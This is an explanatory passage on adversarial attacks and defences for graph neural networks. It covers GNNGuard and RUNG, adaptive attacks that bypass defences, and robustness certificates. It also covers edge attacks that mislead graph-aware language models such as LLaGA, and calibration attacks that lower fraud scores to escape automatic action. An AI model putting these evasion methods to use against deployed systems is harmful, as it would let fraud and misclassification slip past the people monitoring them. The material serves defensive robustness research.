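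In one of Zhang and Zitnik's cases, a paper on internet technology had four citations, and Nettack added four false ones to papers on artificial intelligence. A retrained graph isomorphism network then classified the paper as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, the network classified it correctly and with almost the same confidence as before the attack. A median would have been close to its breakdown point because half the citations were false, but GNNGuard can discount any number of false citations as long as the papers they link look different.

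Across the 40 targets in the main test on Cora, a direct Nettack attack left a GCN with 25.0% accuracy, and GNNGuard raised it to 70.5%. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv, GNNGuard raised accuracy only from 23.5% to 42.5%. When an untargeted attack changed a quarter of Cora's edges, the GCN's accuracy was 53.1% without GNNGuard and 72.9% with it.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *GNNGuard* (2020), the main concern was that the method works only on graphs with homophily. Zhang and Zitnik also offer a version for heterophilous graphs, which compares the small patterns of connections around two nodes instead of their features. This version raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%, but the test used synthetic graphs whose labels depended on exactly those patterns. Users have to know in advance which kind of similarity matters.

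### Defended models in the 2026 benchmark

GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. When attacks changed one edge, it lowered the average misclassification rate over the three networks and seven attacks to 5.01% for evasion and 5.92% for poisoning. On Cora, the misclassification rate under PR-BCD evasion fell from 32.1% with a plain GCN to 8.1% with GNNGuard.

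Once the models had defences, the published attacks lost much of their advantage over simple rules. L1D-RND, the baseline that needs no model, had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The published attacks selected edges to fool an undefended surrogate, and the defences may remove those edges.

On Chameleon, one of the two heterophilous graphs, GNNGuard deleted every edge. All attacks then had a misclassification rate of zero, because changing edges cannot affect a model that no longer uses any. The rate covers only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't show how many correct predictions the model lost because GNNGuard deleted the edges.

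RUNG was the best defence on the two Wikipedia graphs. With one changed edge, PR-BCD flipped 69.9% of a GCN's targets on Squirrel but only 1.7% of RUNG's. Poisoning was more effective against RUNG, with rates between 6% and 21% depending on the attack. Some of those errors probably come from retraining alone, since Nettack had a poisoning rate of 6.5% against RUNG but barely affected the undefended GCN on Squirrel.

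### Attacks designed for the defence

The benchmark included a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and its results differed only marginally from the standard version's. But Ngo and colleagues did not include attacks designed to bypass each defence's particular mechanism. A NeurIPS reviewer of *GNNGuard* (2020) had named the lack of such a test as that paper's main weakness.

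*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) tests seven of the most popular defences, including GNNGuard, against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. The researchers classified 49 published defences by how they work and chose one from nearly every category before running any experiments. They then designed an adaptive attack for each chosen defence.

Adapting an attack to a defence often takes only a small change. The Jaccard defence deletes edges between papers that share too few words, so the attacker adds only edges that pass this filter. If a defence contains a step that blocks gradients, such as a hard threshold, the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation while searching for an attack, then tests the result on the intact defence. The first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard and about three days for SVD-GCN, which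 replaces the graph with a simplified version.

The adaptive attacks lowered the defences' measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacks could change at most 2% of the edges. Edges to nodes with many neighbours were especially effective against it.

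Deleting edges worked unusually well against GNNGuard because the defence can remove false edges but can't restore genuine ones. Filtering out added edges therefore leaves the attacker with deletion, the weaker method, but the model is still vulnerable.

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* repeats this kind of test with RUNG. The next table gives the percentage of target nodes in Cora-ML that each model classified correctly under an adaptive evasion attack. The attack budget is a share of the target's number of edges. SoftMedian approximates a median by giving most weight to the neighbours closest to the median.

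| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| Network without edges | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

With the smallest attack budget, GNNGuard was hardly better than an undefended GCN. It did much worse than in the benchmark, where its misclassification rate was 5%, probably mainly because the attacker now knew about the defence. SoftMedian held up well at first and then collapsed, as expected from the argument about accumulating pulls.

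RUNG lost only about 15 points of accuracy under the largest budget, but at that budget it was slightly less accurate than a network that ignores the edges, so the graph no longer helped. In an untargeted test where the attacker changed 40% of all edges, RUNG's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 65.1%, compared with 65.0% for the network that ignores edges and 48.4% for the GCN. These results come from RUNG's own developers, and the figures for single targets vary by up to about ten points between data splits. Another defence, SVD-GCN, also looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for it.

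These tests all change edges. Only one of the seven defences examined in 2022 came with any discussion of altered features, so the 2022 results are little guide to how the defences would perform against an attacker who controls a few influential nodes and can set their features to anything. RUNG and GNNGuard should give less weight to a hub whose features become extreme, but an attacker could choose features that still resemble those of the hub's neighbours.

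### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a particular prediction. Together, a certificate and a successful attack give a range for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If the certificate covers changes of up to two edges and the best known attack on the same prediction needs five, the smallest successful attack changes three, four or five edges.

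The node with the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 has simple certificates for a single layer. With the median, adding up to four neighbours cannot turn it red, whatever their features. With the mean, there is no certificate unless the features have limits. If no value can be lower than −9, the certificate covers one added edge, because one new neighbour leaves the sum at 1 or more, while two can lower it to −8.

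A certificate that covers changes to edges may not cover a change to a whole node. If an attacker takes over the neighbour with the value 3 and lowers it to −9, the sum falls from 10 to −2 and the mean turns red, although the attacker added no edge. The median tolerates two altered nodes here because the other three values are positive and form a majority.

Whether a certificate counts edges or nodes also matters when an attacker deletes a node. Deleting a large hub removes far more edges than a five-edge certificate covers, yet the target loses only one neighbour, which a certificate that counts nodes can take into account. Such a guarantee is harder to obtain for models with several layers, because one altered node can be part of many of the neighbourhoods on which the target depends.

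A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same, but not that it stays correct. A model that ignores edges has an unlimited certificate against edge changes. If an attacker changes so many edges that a node's true class changes, a certificate covering those changes guarantees that a previously correct prediction is now wrong.

### Language models that read graphs

Some newer systems pass a graph to a large language model, which classifies the nodes. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested two of these, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*. LLaGA lists a node's neighbours, and their neighbours, in a fixed-length sequence. GraphPrompter encodes the graph with a GNN and adds the node's own text. In both, a small trained network converts the graph information into a form that an unchanged language model can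 read.

Olatunji and colleagues changed 10% of the edges with Nettack or with Metattack, an untargeted attack that estimates how each edge affects training. The table gives LLaGA's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 71 | 90 |
| Nettack, before training | 87 | 64 | 89 |
| Nettack, after training | 55 | 59 | 84 |
| Metattack, before training | 79 | 63 | 89 |
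| Metattack, after training | 44 | 50 | 73 |

Metattack halved LLaGA's accuracy on Cora when it changed the graph after training. GraphPrompter's accuracy fell less, from 70% to 56% on Citeseer and from 90% to 77% on Pubmed. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the difference to the node's text, which reaches GraphPrompter's language model unaltered when the attacker changes only edges.

Attacks before training (poisoning) did much less harm than attacks after it (evasion), whereas in the 2026 benchmark poisoning was slightly more effective against ordinary GNNs. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the language model's extra knowledge may help. Retraining may also teach the small network to rely less on a corrupted graph.

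LLaGA is also vulnerable because it uses fixed-length sequences. It reserves, for example, ten places for a node's neighbours and fills the empty ones with placeholders. An attacker can add edges so that unrelated nodes take those places. Doing this after training lowered accuracy on Cora from 89% to 42% with ordinary distant nodes, to 36% with one distant hub and to 30% with several different hubs, so using well-connected nodes made the attack stronger here too.

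These results show that averaging isn't the only source of fragility. LLaGA puts neighbours in a list, where the language model could in principle ignore an odd one, but false edges still mislead it. Both systems use language models from 2023 with seven billion parameters, so the size of the losses may be different for current models.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also distort a model's predicted probabilities without changing any predicted class. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies these calibration attacks. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

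In fraud detection, the attacker could lower a fraudulent account's score from 99% to 60%. The model still classifies the account as fraudulent, but the score may now be too low for automatic action, so a person has to review the case. The attacker could also take a fraudulent account that the model already classifies as legitimate and connect it to highly trusted accounts, which makes the wrong classification look certain. Neither attack changes accuracy or the misclassification rate, so someone monitoring only those figures would miss it.

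Raising a model's confidence is fairly easy. In a first test, edges chosen using gradients pushed it to nearly 100%. Lowering confidence is harder because a single edge can change the predicted class, which the attack is meant to leave unchanged. An earlier method for images narrows the gap between the two most probable classes, but it can stop when each has a probability of 50%, whereas the lowest possible confidence with seven classes is 1/7, or about 14%.

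UGCA, the attack by Dang and colleagues, therefore moves all class probabilities towards equality. It uses the gradients to estimate which edges would change the predicted class and avoids them. If the class changes anyway, UGCA restores the original class before continuing. It also follows several promising sequences of edge changes at once, because the edge that lowers confidence most at one step can lead to a dead end.

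Dang and colleagues report that UGCA substantially increases the calibration error of GNNs while preserving their accuracy, in tests with five calibration methods and four datasets. This is a worst case because the attacker has full access to the model. Dang and colleagues also find that more accurate models and datasets with more classes are more vulnerable. Higher accuracy and more classes both increase the gap between accuracy and confidence that an attack can create by lowering confidence. If an attack could lower the confidence of every prediction to the minimum of 1/*C* with *C* classes, without adding errors, the gap would be the accuracy minus 1/*C*. For a GCN with 81.5% accuracy on Cora's seven classes, that is about 67 percentage points.
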